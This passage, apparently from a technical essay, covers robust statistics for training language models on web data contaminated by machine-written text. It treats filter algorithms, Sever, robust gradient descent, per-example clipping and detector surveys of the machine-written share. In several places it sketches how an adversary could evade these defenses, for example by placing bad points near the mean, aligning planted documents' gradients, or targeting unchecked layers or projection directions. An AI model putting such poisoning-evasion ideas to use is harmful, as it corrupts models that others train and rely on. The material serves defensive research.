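(1 − ε)(variance of the clean group) + ε(variance of the bad group) + ε(1 − ε)D².

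Stability implies that the clean group's variance is not much below 1, and the bad group's variance cannot be negative. So if the total variance is at most 1 + λ, D² is at most of order λ/ε + δ²/ε². The sample mean differs from the clean group's mean by εD, which is therefore at most of order √(ελ) + δ. Stability also implies that the clean group's mean is within δ of the true mean.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.11, a largest variance of 2.9 guarantees an error below 0.5, whether there are ten dimensions or 10,000. Anyone can check this guarantee from the contaminated data without knowing which points are bad.

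### The filter step by step

If the largest variance is too high, the algorithm has to remove points until it falls. Diakonikolas and Kane give a version that needs only the stability condition:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix and its eigenvector v. The eigenvalue is the variance in direction v.
3. If the eigenvalue is at most 1 + 8δ²/ε, return the current mean and stop.
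4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the current mean in direction v. Keep the scores of the highest-scoring share ε of the points, and set all other scores to zero.
5. Remove each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. Go back to step 1.

The algorithm removes at least the highest-scoring point in every round, so it must end. It will usually remove some clean points too, which is unavoidable. A 2009 method for a related problem removed only points that had to be outliers, so its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

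The filter must remove at least as many bad points as clean ones in expectation. The expected number of removals in each group is proportional to the group's total score, so it is enough to show that clean points hold at most half of the score. Let the largest variance be 1 + λ. By stability, the clean points account for a variance of about 1, so most of the excess λ must come from the bad points, whose scores add up to at least ⅔λ times the number of clean points. Stability also means that removing any small group of clean points barely changes their variance. This limits the total score of the most extreme clean points to about 2δ²/ε times the number of clean points, plus smaller terms. The filter only runs when λ is above 8δ²/ε, so the bad points' total score is more than 5δ²/ε times the number of clean points, which is over twice the clean points' limit before the smaller terms are added.

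An unlucky run could still remove too many clean points. We can bound this risk by counting the clean points that are missing plus the bad points that are still present. In a sample of n points under strong contamination, this count starts at 2εn because the adversary replaced εn clean points with bad ones. Its expected value never rises and it is never negative, so the probability that it ever triples is at most 1/3. So with probability at least 2/3, the filter never loses more than a 6ε fraction of the clean points.

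At ε = 0.05 that limit is 30% of the clean data, which shows how loose the constants in the proof are. If the algorithm removes points independently, the failure probability becomes exponentially small in εn. It can also avoid randomness by reducing each point's weight in proportion to its score.

### An example in 10,000 dimensions

Take four million points from the earlier example. There are 3.8 million clean points, and 200,000 bad points that sit 1 above the true mean in every coordinate. The variance of any single coordinate is

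0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 1² = 0.9975,

slightly below the clean value of 1. Nothing looks wrong in any coordinate. Each pair of coordinates has a correlation of just under 0.05, which also looks harmless, but over 10,000 coordinates these correlations add up. In the direction of the bad points the variance is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 100² ≈ 476.

In every perpendicular direction the variance is about 0.95, so the top eigenvector points almost exactly at the bad points. The sample mean has moved 5 in that direction, so the bad points are 95 away from it and score about 9,025 each. Clean points score 26 on average, and even the most extreme of the 3.8 million scores only about 100. The bad points are therefore exactly the highest-scoring 5%, and because they all have the highest score, the filter removes all of them in one round. The largest eigenvalue of the remaining points is about 1.1,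 so the algorithm stops. Its final error of 0.05 is entirely sampling noise.

An adversary who knows the stopping rule would put the bad points closer to the mean. The variance stays below 2.9 if they are at most about 6.4 away, and at that distance they shift the mean by 0.32. The filter would remove none of them. Its guarantee covers only the estimate of the mean. The remaining dataset can still contain many bad points that hardly affect the mean, so the filter alone is not enough for someone who wants a clean corpus.

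### What the theorems guarantee

How small the error can be depends on what we assume about the clean data. The table shows Diakonikolas and Kane's results for strong contamination. The error shown is only the part caused by contamination, and the numbers leave out constants and logarithmic factors in the sample size.

| Clean data | Error | Samples needed | Error at ε = 0.05 | Samples at ε = 0.05, d = 10,000 |
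|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, covariance known | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 0.09 | 4 million |
| Bounded fourth moments, covariance known | ε^(3/4) | d/ε^(3/2) | 0.11 | 890,000 |
| Covariance unknown, variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | d/ε | 0.22 | 200,000 |

Sub-Gaussian means that the tails in every direction are no heavier than a Gaussian's. If the variance is at most σ² instead of 1, the error in the last row becomes σ√ε. No method can improve on the error for any of these classes by more than a constant factor. In the last row, for example, a clean distribution may have 5% of its own points 4.5 standard deviations from the rest. These points move the mean by 0.22, and no method can distinguish them from contamination.

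A known covariance is a strong assumption. If the clean variance in some direction is known only to be at most 1 and is actually 0.5, an adversary can add 0.5 to it without being detected, and so move the mean by about √(0.05 × 0.5) = 0.16. The covariance could be estimated first, but *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026), which uses a filter to average gradients, points out that this means solving a harder statistical problem to solve an easier one. Diakonikolas and colleagues need about d²/ε² samples to estimate the covariance of Gaussian data. With 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.05, that is 40 billion samples, about four times the number of documents left in *Olmo 3* after deduplication.

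This is a problem for web text. A developer can represent each document as a list of numbers, but nobody knows in advance the covariance of those numbers for clean documents. The developer could estimate it from a web archive collected before 2022. A bound in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) suggests that if the estimate is wrong by an amount τ, the extra error is of order √(ετ). With τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is about 0.07, compared with 0.22 for the last row of the table. A rough covariance could therefore be useful, provided that the spread of human writing has changed less than its average.

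Oliveira and colleagues also show that the number of samples needed can depend on the effective rank rather than on d. The effective rank is the total variance over all dimensions divided by the variance in the most variable direction. If a few directions account for most of the variation among documents, far fewer samples are enough.

The four methods of Oliveira and colleagues change the weights of points gradually, and their guarantee holds only for limited contamination. The share of the data that the algorithm may discard must be slightly larger than ε and less than 1/3. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt had already shown that at 1/3 or above, such a procedure can end with weights arbitrarily far from the best ones. Oliveira and colleagues saw the same threshold in numerical experiments with all four methods. Their guarantee therefore does not cover ε = 0.35, although the median still works at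 that level in one dimension.

### Running time and memory

Each round of the filter takes roughly nd operations, about as many as reading the data once. An adversary can force it to take on the order of d rounds by spreading the bad points over many perpendicular directions, because the filter deals with one direction at a time. The worst-case running time is therefore about nd², which is 4 × 10¹⁴ operations in the example above. Diakonikolas and Kane report that the filter usually needs only a handful of rounds on real datasets.

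Later algorithms handle many directions at once, which reduces the number of rounds to a power of a logarithm and the total time to about nd. That is nearly as fast as computing an ordinary mean. Oliveira and colleagues still call one of these algorithms, published by Dong, Hopkins and Li in 2019, the fastest method of this type.

Memory was a bigger obstacle, because earlier algorithms needed access to every point in every round, and four million points in 10,000 dimensions are 40 billion numbers. In d dimensions, storing the filters instead of the surviving points still takes about d² numbers, since there can be up to d filters, each consisting of a cutoff and a direction described by d numbers.

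Diakonikolas and colleagues solved this with a streaming algorithm. It uses a filter that needs few rounds and treats each round as a rule for rejecting new data as it arrives. The algorithm reads each point once without storing it, and its memory use is proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors. It has the same error guarantees as the ordinary filter under total variation contamination, but it needs about d times as many samples. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this means two billion points if the covariance is unknown, and 40 billion for sub-Gaussian data with known covariance.

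### The filter in experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They generated Gaussian data in 100 to 400 dimensions with ε = 0.1, using 1,000 points per dimension, or 100,000 to 400,000 in total. Their benchmark was the mean of the clean points alone, which is roughly the best estimate possible even if every bad point were labelled. The filter's error was almost identical to the benchmark's at every dimension tested. The method of Lai, Rao and Vempala had the second-lowest error. The errors of the ordinary mean, pruning, the geometric median and RANSAC (a method that fits many small random subsets) all grew with the dimension.

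The results for covariance were more striking. With ε = 0.05 and up to 100 dimensions, the filter's error exceeded the benchmark by about 0.0001 in the higher dimensions, while the error of Lai and colleagues' method exceeded it by 0.1 to 2.

These results came from a modified version of the theoretical algorithm. A direct implementation often removed no outliers because its thresholds were so cautious, so the researchers adjusted the threshold automatically until each filtering step removed between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points. This requires a good estimate of ε. The researchers also chose the contaminating distributions themselves, and an adversary who had studied the tuned filter might have found more damaging ones.

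Their last experiment used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. An earlier study had found that the two directions of greatest variation in these data reproduce a rough map of Europe. Adding noise ruined the map, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed some real people's data, especially from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey, and the researchers thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers in a mostly Western European sample.

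This side effect would be serious for web text. Documents in a rare dialect or on an unusual subject belong to P, but a method that scores points by their distance from the majority can fail to distinguish them from contamination. The theorems allow this because losing a small share of the clean points has little effect on the overall mean, even though it can greatly harm a model's knowledge of that dialect.

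### What efficient algorithms probably cannot do

For exactly Gaussian data, the best possible error is of order ε, and the filter's error is larger by a factor of √log(1/ε). The gap arises when the adversary can remove clean points as well as add bad ones. The adversary can remove the most extreme clean points in some direction, which lowers the variance there, and then add bad points until the variance is back to 1. At ε = 0.001, this moves the mean by 0.0036 without changing the covariance matrix, while the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve is about 0.0025.

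In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) give strong evidence that no fast algorithm can close this gap. They study statistical query algorithms, which never see individual data points and can only request the average of a bounded function over the distribution, accurate to within some tolerance. In practice, estimating an average to within t takes about 1/t² samples. Nearly all known statistical methods with proven guarantees, including the filter, can work within these limits.

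In their proof, the true mean is shifted along a single unknown direction. The contaminated data are exactly Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. Along the unknown direction, the adversary arranges the data so that the mean, the variance and several higher moments match those of a standard Gaussian. Simple statistics therefore give no clue to the direction, and the algorithm has to search for it. A high-dimensional space has an enormous number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, and a query that would reveal one of them gives almost no information about the rest. Any statistical query algorithm with an error of order ε therefore needs more than polynomial time. The same paper gives an algorithm that reaches this error by using higher moments, and its running time roughly matches the lower bound.

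This obstacle does not arise in Huber's model, where any shift much larger than ε must raise the variance by a detectable amount, and a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve error of order ε. Since most machine-written pages fit that model, the harder case matters mainly for deliberate attacks. Even in that case, the factor √log(1/ε) is only 2.6 at ε = 0.001.

The gap is larger when the covariance is unknown but the clean data have bounded fourth moments. An estimator with unlimited computing time could reach an error of ε^(3/4), but the filter can only reach √ε. At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, these errors are 0.006 and 0.032, so the filter's is more than five times larger. According to Oliveira and colleagues, lower bounds suggest that no efficient statistical query algorithm can do better unless its sample size grows at least as fast as the square of the dimension.

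To improve on √ε with current techniques, an algorithm would have to verify that a set of points has bounded fourth moments. Hopkins and Li showed in 2019 that this is computationally intractable if the small-set expansion hypothesis, a well-known conjecture, is true. For some distributions, including Gaussians, an algorithm can certify bounds on the moments with a short algebraic proof. A smaller error is then possible in polynomial time, but the algorithm needs many more samples and must solve very large optimization problems.

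Contamination can also increase the data that a fast algorithm needs. Suppose that only k of the d coordinates of the mean differ from zero. With clean data, a fast method can estimate the mean from about k log d samples. With contaminated data, that many samples are still enough in principle, but the known fast methods need about k² log d, which is a hundred times as many when k = 100. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that statistical query algorithms cannot do substantially better, even in Huber's model. Researchers have therefore concentrated on speed. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) keeps the randomized filter described above but replaces the eigenvector computation with a search for directions that involve only a few coordinates.

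None of these results rules out a new type of fast algorithm. The statistical query bounds hold without unproved assumptions, but only for algorithms that work through such queries. The argument about fourth moments depends on a conjecture and applies only to methods that resemble the existing ones.

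## From estimating an average to training a model

A language model is not a mean, but every step of its training depends on one. Let ℓ(θ; x) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on document x. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ; x) lists the slope of that loss for each parameter, so a small move against the gradient lowers the loss on that document. Gradient descent moves against the average gradient of n documents:

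θ_new = θ − η · (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ),

where η is the step size. This is the usual way to carry out empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data.

If a share ε of the documents comes from Q, the average gradient is (1 − ε)g_P + εg_Q, where g_P and g_Q are the average gradients of the clean and contaminating documents. Training settles where this sum is zero. At ε = 0.1, g_P is then one ninth as long as g_Q and points the opposite way. The loss on clean documents could still fall, but the parameters stop changing because the two terms cancel. Training on a robust estimate of g_P instead would let them keep changing.

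Some contamination needs no such remedy. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) compared gradients at the start of training. Gradients from clean examples had an average similarity of 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, while those from randomly corrupted examples pointed in random directions. The corrupted gradients therefore largely cancel in an ordinary average, as bad points do when they are scattered randomly around a mean. Gradients from machine-written pages probably cancel less, because texts from the same model share habits of style. An attacker can also design planted documents so that their gradients point in similar directions.

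### Robust gradient descent

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, replaced the average with a robust estimate at every step:

1. Split the data into as many batches as there will be steps, so that each step uses fresh examples.
2. Compute the gradient of every example in the batch.
3. Estimate the mean of these gradients robustly.
4. Move the parameters against the estimate. If they leave the allowed set, return them to its nearest point.

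For the third step they adapted the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala, which discards gross outliers and divides the space into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. Contamination cannot have moved the mean far in the low-variance half, so an ordinary average is good enough there. The method then divides the high-variance half in the same way, and continues until one dimension is left.

Their main theorem covers strongly convex losses. The expected loss on clean data must curve upward in every direction, at a rate between τ_ℓ and τ_u. Let θ* be the best parameters, and suppose that the error of the gradient estimate is at most α‖θ − θ*‖ + β. If α is below τ_ℓ and η = 2/(τ_ℓ + τ_u), the distance from θ* after t steps is at most

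κᵗ × (initial distance) + β/(1 − κ), with κ = (τ_u − τ_ℓ)/(τ_u + τ_ℓ) + ηα.

For example, τ_ℓ = 1, τ_u = 3 and α = 0.2 give κ = 0.6. Ten steps shrink the first term to 0.6% of the initial distance, but the second term is an error floor that stays at 2.5β however long training continues. With unlimited data, β is of order √(ε log d) times the spread of the clean gradients, where d is the number of parameters.

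In simulated regressions with ε = 0.1, this method's error did not grow with the dimension, unlike the errors of the competing methods. The researchers also covered parts of face photographs with blocks and then reconstructed the photographs. The method's average error was 0.09, compared with 0.13 to 0.21 for the other methods and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction.

The method needs ε as an input, but ordinary validation cannot determine it because the validation data are contaminated too. Prasad and colleagues instead ran a tournament among models trained with different guesses for ε, which worked about as well in simulations as knowing the true value.

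### Sever

Running a robust estimator at every step is expensive. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, proposed running it only after ordinary training has finished:

1. Train in the usual way until the average gradient is close to zero.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction v in which these gradients vary most.
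4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component along v, and let the filter remove some of the highest scorers.
5. If the filter removed anything, train again on the remaining examples. Otherwise stop.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the clean gradients still average 1 in some direction when training stops. The contaminating gradients must average −9 in that direction for the overall average to be zero. As in mean estimation, this gap inflates the variance. If the clean gradients have a variance of 1, the total variance is at least 9.9, and the filter can detect the excess. If no direction has excess variance, the average clean gradient must be small, and training has stopped at an acceptable point.

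The guarantee depends on the shape of the loss. Let γ be the largest slope that remains when ordinary training stops, σ the standard deviation of the clean gradients in their most variable direction, and r the radius of the set of allowed parameters. With probability at least 9/10:

- For a non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, no small move lowers the clean loss at a rate above γ + O(σ√ε).
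- For a convex loss, the clean loss is within O((γ + σ√ε)r) of the best possible.
- For a strongly convex loss, it is within O((γ² + εσ²)/τ_ℓ) of the best possible.

None of these errors grows with d as long as σ does not. The non-convex guarantee is much weaker than the other two because a point where the loss is flat can be a bad solution. Pretraining also usually stops when the token budget runs out, when γ may still be large.

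The experiments used two convex learners, a support vector machine (a linear classifier) and ridge regression, and no neural networks. On Enron emails with 1% planted examples, the classifier trained with Sever misclassified at most 7.4% of test emails, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for competing defenses under their worst attacks. The error without contamination was 3%. On a drug-discovery dataset with 10% planted examples, the squared error was 1.42 with Sever, 1.51 to 2.33 with the other defenses, and 1.23 without contamination.

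The other defenses removed examples with a large loss, a large gradient or unusual features. The planted examples looked ordinary by all these measures, so several defenses removed mostly good data and did worse than using no defense.

Sever also had trouble at 3% contamination, where its error on the emails reached 13.5%. The classifier had learned to classify some planted emails correctly, which gave them a gradient of zero, so the filter could not detect them until it had removed others. A third round of filtering brought the error back to 7.4% or less.

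This is good early evidence on small problems, but the theorems don't cover it. Sever's guarantee for this type of classifier requires about d/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The email data had 5,116 features, so at ε = 0.01 the guarantee requires about 510,000 examples, and the researchers had 4,137.

### The guarantee at pretraining scale

At 1,000 tokens per document, a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens is trained on 260 million documents. With ε = 0.1, d/ε is 130 billion, which is 500 times that number and 13 times the number of documents *Olmo 3* had left after removing copies.

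If developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter, the shortfall is a factor of 50/ε regardless of model size. Training a small model for much longer reduces the shortfall, but the model would need 10,000 tokens per parameter to satisfy the bound at ε = 0.1.

The theorems assume independent examples. The tokens of a document are far from independent, so counting tokens instead of documents is not valid, even though the token count of 260 billion is more than 130 billion.

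The figure d/ε understates how many examples Sever's guarantee requires. The general theorem multiplies it by L²/σ², where L is the largest possible distance between one example's gradient and the clean average. If clean gradients vary equally in every direction, this factor is at least about d. For linear regression, the stated requirement is d⁵/ε² examples. Under the bound of Prasad and colleagues, bringing the sampling term down to √ε takes about d²/ε examples per step, or 10²¹ for this model.

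Sever could still work despite the shortfall, as it did on the emails with about 1/120 of the examples the theorem requires. But a developer who ran it on a language model would be relying on experiments with small linear models, with no guarantee from the theorem against an attack that nobody had tried.

Storage is a more concrete obstacle. A matrix of gradients with one row per document and one column per parameter would have 3.4 × 10¹⁸ entries, or 6.8 exabytes at two bytes each. Computing the gradients takes about as much computation as training on every document once more. Two rounds of filtering would take about five times the computation of ordinary training, because they require three training runs and two passes to compute gradients. Finding the most variable direction without storing the matrix would take further passes.

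Robust gradient descent needs only one batch of gradients at a time, but a batch is much smaller than the dataset. For a model with a billion parameters and ε = 0.1, even a batch of half a million documents is 20,000 times smaller than d/ε.

Training software makes this harder by adding up the gradients of a batch before anyone can inspect them separately. According to *ZEMA* (2026), a paper on training optimizers, measuring the spread of these gradients directly requires the processors to write and reread a gradient for every example. They must also exchange information three times per step, and each exchange must wait for the previous one to finish.

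Simpler statistics can require much less memory. Roulet and Agarwala (2025), in *Per-example Gradients*, computed the average squared gradient of each parameter across examples in a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, and peak memory hardly changed. This is because transformers already need a lot of memory for intermediate results, and the program can reuse that memory for individual gradients. However, Sever relies on how the gradients of different parameters vary together, which can't be computed from the average squared gradient of each parameter.

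### Reducing the number of dimensions

If the clean gradients had the same variance σ² in all 13 billion directions, the average of 260 million of them would have a sampling error of σ√(d/n) ≈ 7σ even without contamination. Training on this much data still works, perhaps because gradients vary mainly in far fewer directions or because errors in most directions do little harm.

The first possibility would help. Oliveira and colleagues showed that the sample size needed to estimate a mean can depend on the effective rank instead of d. If d/ε became (effective rank)/ε, then 260 million documents would be enough for an effective rank of up to 26 million, or 0.2% of the number of parameters. This is plausible, but it would cover the gradients at only one fixed setting of the parameters, while Sever's theorem needs its conditions to hold at every setting that training might reach.

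A low effective rank also increases the error. For a fixed total variance V, the variance in the most variable direction is V divided by the effective rank, so the error σ√ε is √(εV/rank). This is ten times larger at a rank of 10,000 than at a rank of a million. When clean documents differ strongly in a few directions, contamination in those directions is harder to detect. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe this as a weakness of Sever and note that real data often have a few such directions.

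Random projections would solve the storage problem by replacing each gradient with, say, 10,000 random combinations of its entries, which roughly preserves lengths and angles. The matrix for 260 million documents would shrink from 6.8 exabytes to 5.2 terabytes, and d/ε would fall to 100,000.

Whether the projected gradients still reveal contamination again depends on the effective rank. If it is below 10,000, the projection loses little. If clean gradients vary equally in all 13 billion directions, each projected direction collects the variance of 1.3 million original ones, and a shift about 1,100 times larger than without projection can go undetected. Developers would also have to choose the projection after collecting the data and keep it secret, because an attacker who knew it could shift the gradient in directions that the projection erases.

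Another option is to use the gradients from only one layer. A square weight matrix with 5,000 rows, a realistic size for a model like this, has 25 million entries. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 250 million examples, just under the number available. Using one layer could work against ordinary machine-written text, which probably affects many layers at once. But it gives no guarantee for the other layers, and an attacker could design documents whose gradients look normal in the layer developers check.

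*Traceprop* (2026) shows that much of the machinery for filtering training examples by their gradients already exists. For each example, the system stores only a compressed gradient, taken from just the small adapter layers added to the model for fine-tuning. In a test batch, its gradients before compression matched those computed one example at a time. The system was designed to trace a model's behavior back to training examples, but a filter could use the same records.

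### Clipping gradients in language models

The robust method closest to current practice is per-example clipping, which shortens every gradient longer than some threshold c to length c. Contaminating documents can then contribute at most εc to the average. But c has to be close to the length of a typical clean gradient, or clipping distorts the clean data. That length is σ times the square root of the effective rank. At a rank of 10,000 and ε = 0.1, contamination can still contribute 10σ, while the filter's error is of order 0.3σ. Clipping therefore has the same weakness as discarding points by their distance from the mean.

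Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, tested per-sample clipping on ordinary data without planted contamination. An image classifier reached 64.6% test accuracy with this method, compared with 58.8% with standard clipping of the whole batch. Training took a third longer, but the advantage remained when both methods had equal training time. For the language model GPT-2, the gain did not make up for the extra time. A version that takes less compute, clipping the average gradient of every eight sequences, lowered the validation loss of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from 3.292 to 3.283. Their theory concerns clean gradients that are occasionally very large, so it gives no bound in terms of ε.

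A cruder way of limiting each example's influence can make training worse. Roulet and Agarwala trained a language model with 151 million parameters using only the sign of each example's gradient for each parameter, so an example with a large gradient counted no more than any other. The model trained much worse than when they averaged the gradients first and then took the sign. They suggest that a single example's gradient is so noisy that its sign carries little information.

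Wang (2024), in *Revisit Micro-batch Clipping*, comes closer to a theory of contamination. He assumes that a share ε of gradients is unhelpful, meaning perpendicular to the clean ones and of limited length. Scaling the average gradient of each small group of examples to the same length then makes training converge faster, but leaves a bias that more steps cannot remove. The assumption does not cover attackers, who would not choose perpendicular gradients. The method improved vision and language models but worked less well on data from several domains, especially when the domains differed in size. Wang suggests it may treat the smaller domains as unhelpful data, much as the filter treated the few Turkish people in the genetic data as outliers.

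Only one of these experiments used per-example clipping at pretraining scale, and it did so for a different purpose. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters, trained on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens in 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each. The developers clipped the gradient of every sequence and added random noise so that the model would reveal almost nothing about any one sequence. The model answered 52% of questions correctly on an easy science test and 11% on a trivia test. A Gemma 3 model of the same size, trained without these measures, scored 71% and 40%. The comparison does not separate the effect of clipping from the effect of the noise.

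The privacy guarantee is also a weak form of robustness. Removing one sequence from the training data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4, plus a tiny constant. But these factors multiply with each sequence removed, so the limit for ten sequences is already e²⁰, or about 485 million. The guarantee is therefore useless when a tenth of the corpus is contaminated.

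None of these experiments tested robust training against known contamination at pretraining scale. *VaultGemma*'s developers have the software for a first test. They could add a known share of machine-written text to a corpus, then train the same model on it with clipping but no noise.

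## Measuring the machine-written share, and the cost of not knowing it

Several of the methods described need a value for ε, or at least an upper limit. For machine-written web text, the best evidence comes from surveys in which researchers run a detector (a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text) over a large sample of pages. Their headline figures range from 10% to 50%, mainly because they count different things.

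### What the surveys counted

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2021 to July 2026. They scored the pages with Open Pangram, a free detector whose scores run from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely machine-written), and flagged every page that scored 0.2 or more. Their count therefore includes pages that a person wrote and an AI substantially edited. They flagged 10% of the July 2026 sample.

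Many pages in that sample are older than ChatGPT. The detector flagged 35% of the dated pages published after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. If dated pages were typical, pages published since the release would make up only about 26% of the crawl, because 0.26 × 35% + 0.74 × 1% is roughly 10%. That is possible, but dated pages may also contain more machine-written text than undated ones.

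In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) at Stanford, Imperial College London and the Internet Archive looked only at new pages. They sampled web addresses that the archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and took the oldest copy of each. They ran the commercial detector Pangram v3 on the longest paragraph of each English page, and dropped pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

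Graphite, a search-marketing firm, counted only articles. Its first count covered 65,000 URLs with publication dates from January 2020 to May 2025. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, machine-written articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024, and the two have been about equal since. Its second count, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, used three detectors and put the machine-written share of new articles at 36% a year after ChatGPT's release, 48% after two years, and roughly 50% since early 2025.

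*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey and covers every language. It uses 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and corrects for detector errors.

| Survey | Pages counted | What counts as machine-written | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
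| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited with AI | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT's release | Written or substantially edited with AI | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted, judged by one paragraph | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, since early 2025 | Most of the text AI-written or AI-assisted | 50% |
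| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with enough text, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited | 33% |

The age of the pages explains much of the spread. A crawl contains pages from many years, so its machine-written share lags behind the share among new pages.

Counting sites instead of pages also raises the figure. Visokay and colleagues note that the Internet Archive sample took one address per site, so a site with one page counted as much as a site with a million. They also ranked sites by how many important sites link to them, and found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group and 11.6% in the most-linked group. The least-linked group makes up 90% of sites but only about two fifths of pages, so counting sites gives it more than twice the weight that counting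 pages would.

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) explains that Graphite counts an article only if detectors attribute most of its text to AI writing or assistance. An article with a few AI-polished paragraphs might count for Pew but not for Graphite. This difference in definitions would lower Graphite's share relative to Pew's, yet Graphite's share is the highest, probably because it covers only new articles.

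The surveys also disagree about the trend. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If a constant half of new pages were machine-written, the share of all pages should rise more slowly as it approached 50%. The plateau may therefore apply to articles but not to other pages, such as those of shops and small businesses. Faster replacement of old pages could also explain the difference.

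### Correcting for detector errors

A detector misses some machine-written pages and flags some human ones. Let s be its true positive rate, the share of machine-written pages that it flags, and a its false positive rate, the share of human pages that it flags. If a share ε of pages is machine-written, the flagged share is

f = εs + (1 − ε)a.

Solving for ε gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

ε = (f − a)/(s − a).

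Pages from before ChatGPT provide the false positive rate. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of the pages that Bestvater and colleagues sampled from 2021 and 2022. Pangram's commercial detector flagged very few of them, so nearly all these flags are probably errors. For the true positive rate, Visokay and colleagues measured 72.5% for Open Pangram on fully AI-generated English text, after leaving out test sets that overlapped with the detector's training data. With these values, the 10% flagged in July 2026 becomes

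(0.10 − 0.01)/(0.725 − 0.01) = 12.6%.

With 10,000 pages, sampling error adds about 0.8 percentage points of uncertainty either way. The true positive rate adds more, because it ranged from 66% to 100% on different English test sets. The estimated machine-written share is 13.8% at the lowest rate and 9.1% at the highest.

The false positive rate matters most where machine-written text is rare. The next table shows the correction for each type of domain, using that type's flagged share from 2021 and 2022 as its false positive rate.

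| Domain | Flagged, 2021–2022 | Flagged, early 2024 | Flagged, early 2025 | Flagged, 2026 | Corrected, 2026 | Estimate by Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 9.4% | 11.6% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 5.8% |

With the overall false positive rate of 1%, the corrected share for .gov would be negative. Even with the right rate, the corrected share is very uncertain because it depends on about five flagged pages out of 669.

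The domains are in the same order in the last two columns, but the levels differ, even though both surveys used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages. Part of the gap comes from the choice of pages. Only 58% of Common Crawl captures contain at least 500 characters of main text. If the same holds for English pages, and the shorter ones contain no AI text, then 32.8% of the longer pages is about 19% of all English pages, still well above the other survey's 12.6%.

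The rest may come from how each team used the detector. Bestvater and colleagues gave it the whole text of each page, including any menus and footers, while Visokay and colleagues first extracted the main text. The teams also chose their thresholds differently. On English-only pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues had a false positive rate of 4.5%, several times the rate in the Pew survey. A setting that flags fewer human pages usually catches fewer machine-written ones. If Pew's setting caught 48% of machine-written pages instead of 72.5%, its corrected share would also be 19%. Neither team measured what share of machine-written pages its setting caught.

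The detector's error rates also vary within a single survey. Visokay and colleagues found a false positive rate of 28.5% on pages that mix English with another language. Errors tended to cluster by site, probably because the detector reacted to page templates. It caught only 36% of machine-written texts in other languages. The researchers therefore estimated separate error rates for different kinds of pages, and combined Open Pangram with a second detector for English.

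Correcting for the detector's errors changes the estimated share little when that share is near one half and the detector is accurate. In Graphite's own tests, its first detector had a false positive rate of 4.2% and a true positive rate of 99.4%. With those rates, a flagged share of 50% gives a corrected share of 48%. But Graphite measured the true positive rate only on articles it had generated with GPT-4o. If the detector caught 80% of machine-written articles on the real web, the corrected share would be 60%.

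A lower bound on the share is easier to establish. Since s cannot exceed 1, ε is at least (f − a)/(1 − a). Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, took this approach with newly created articles. Their detectors, set to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, flagged over 5% of new English ones. At least 4% of the new articles were therefore machine-written, however many the detectors missed.

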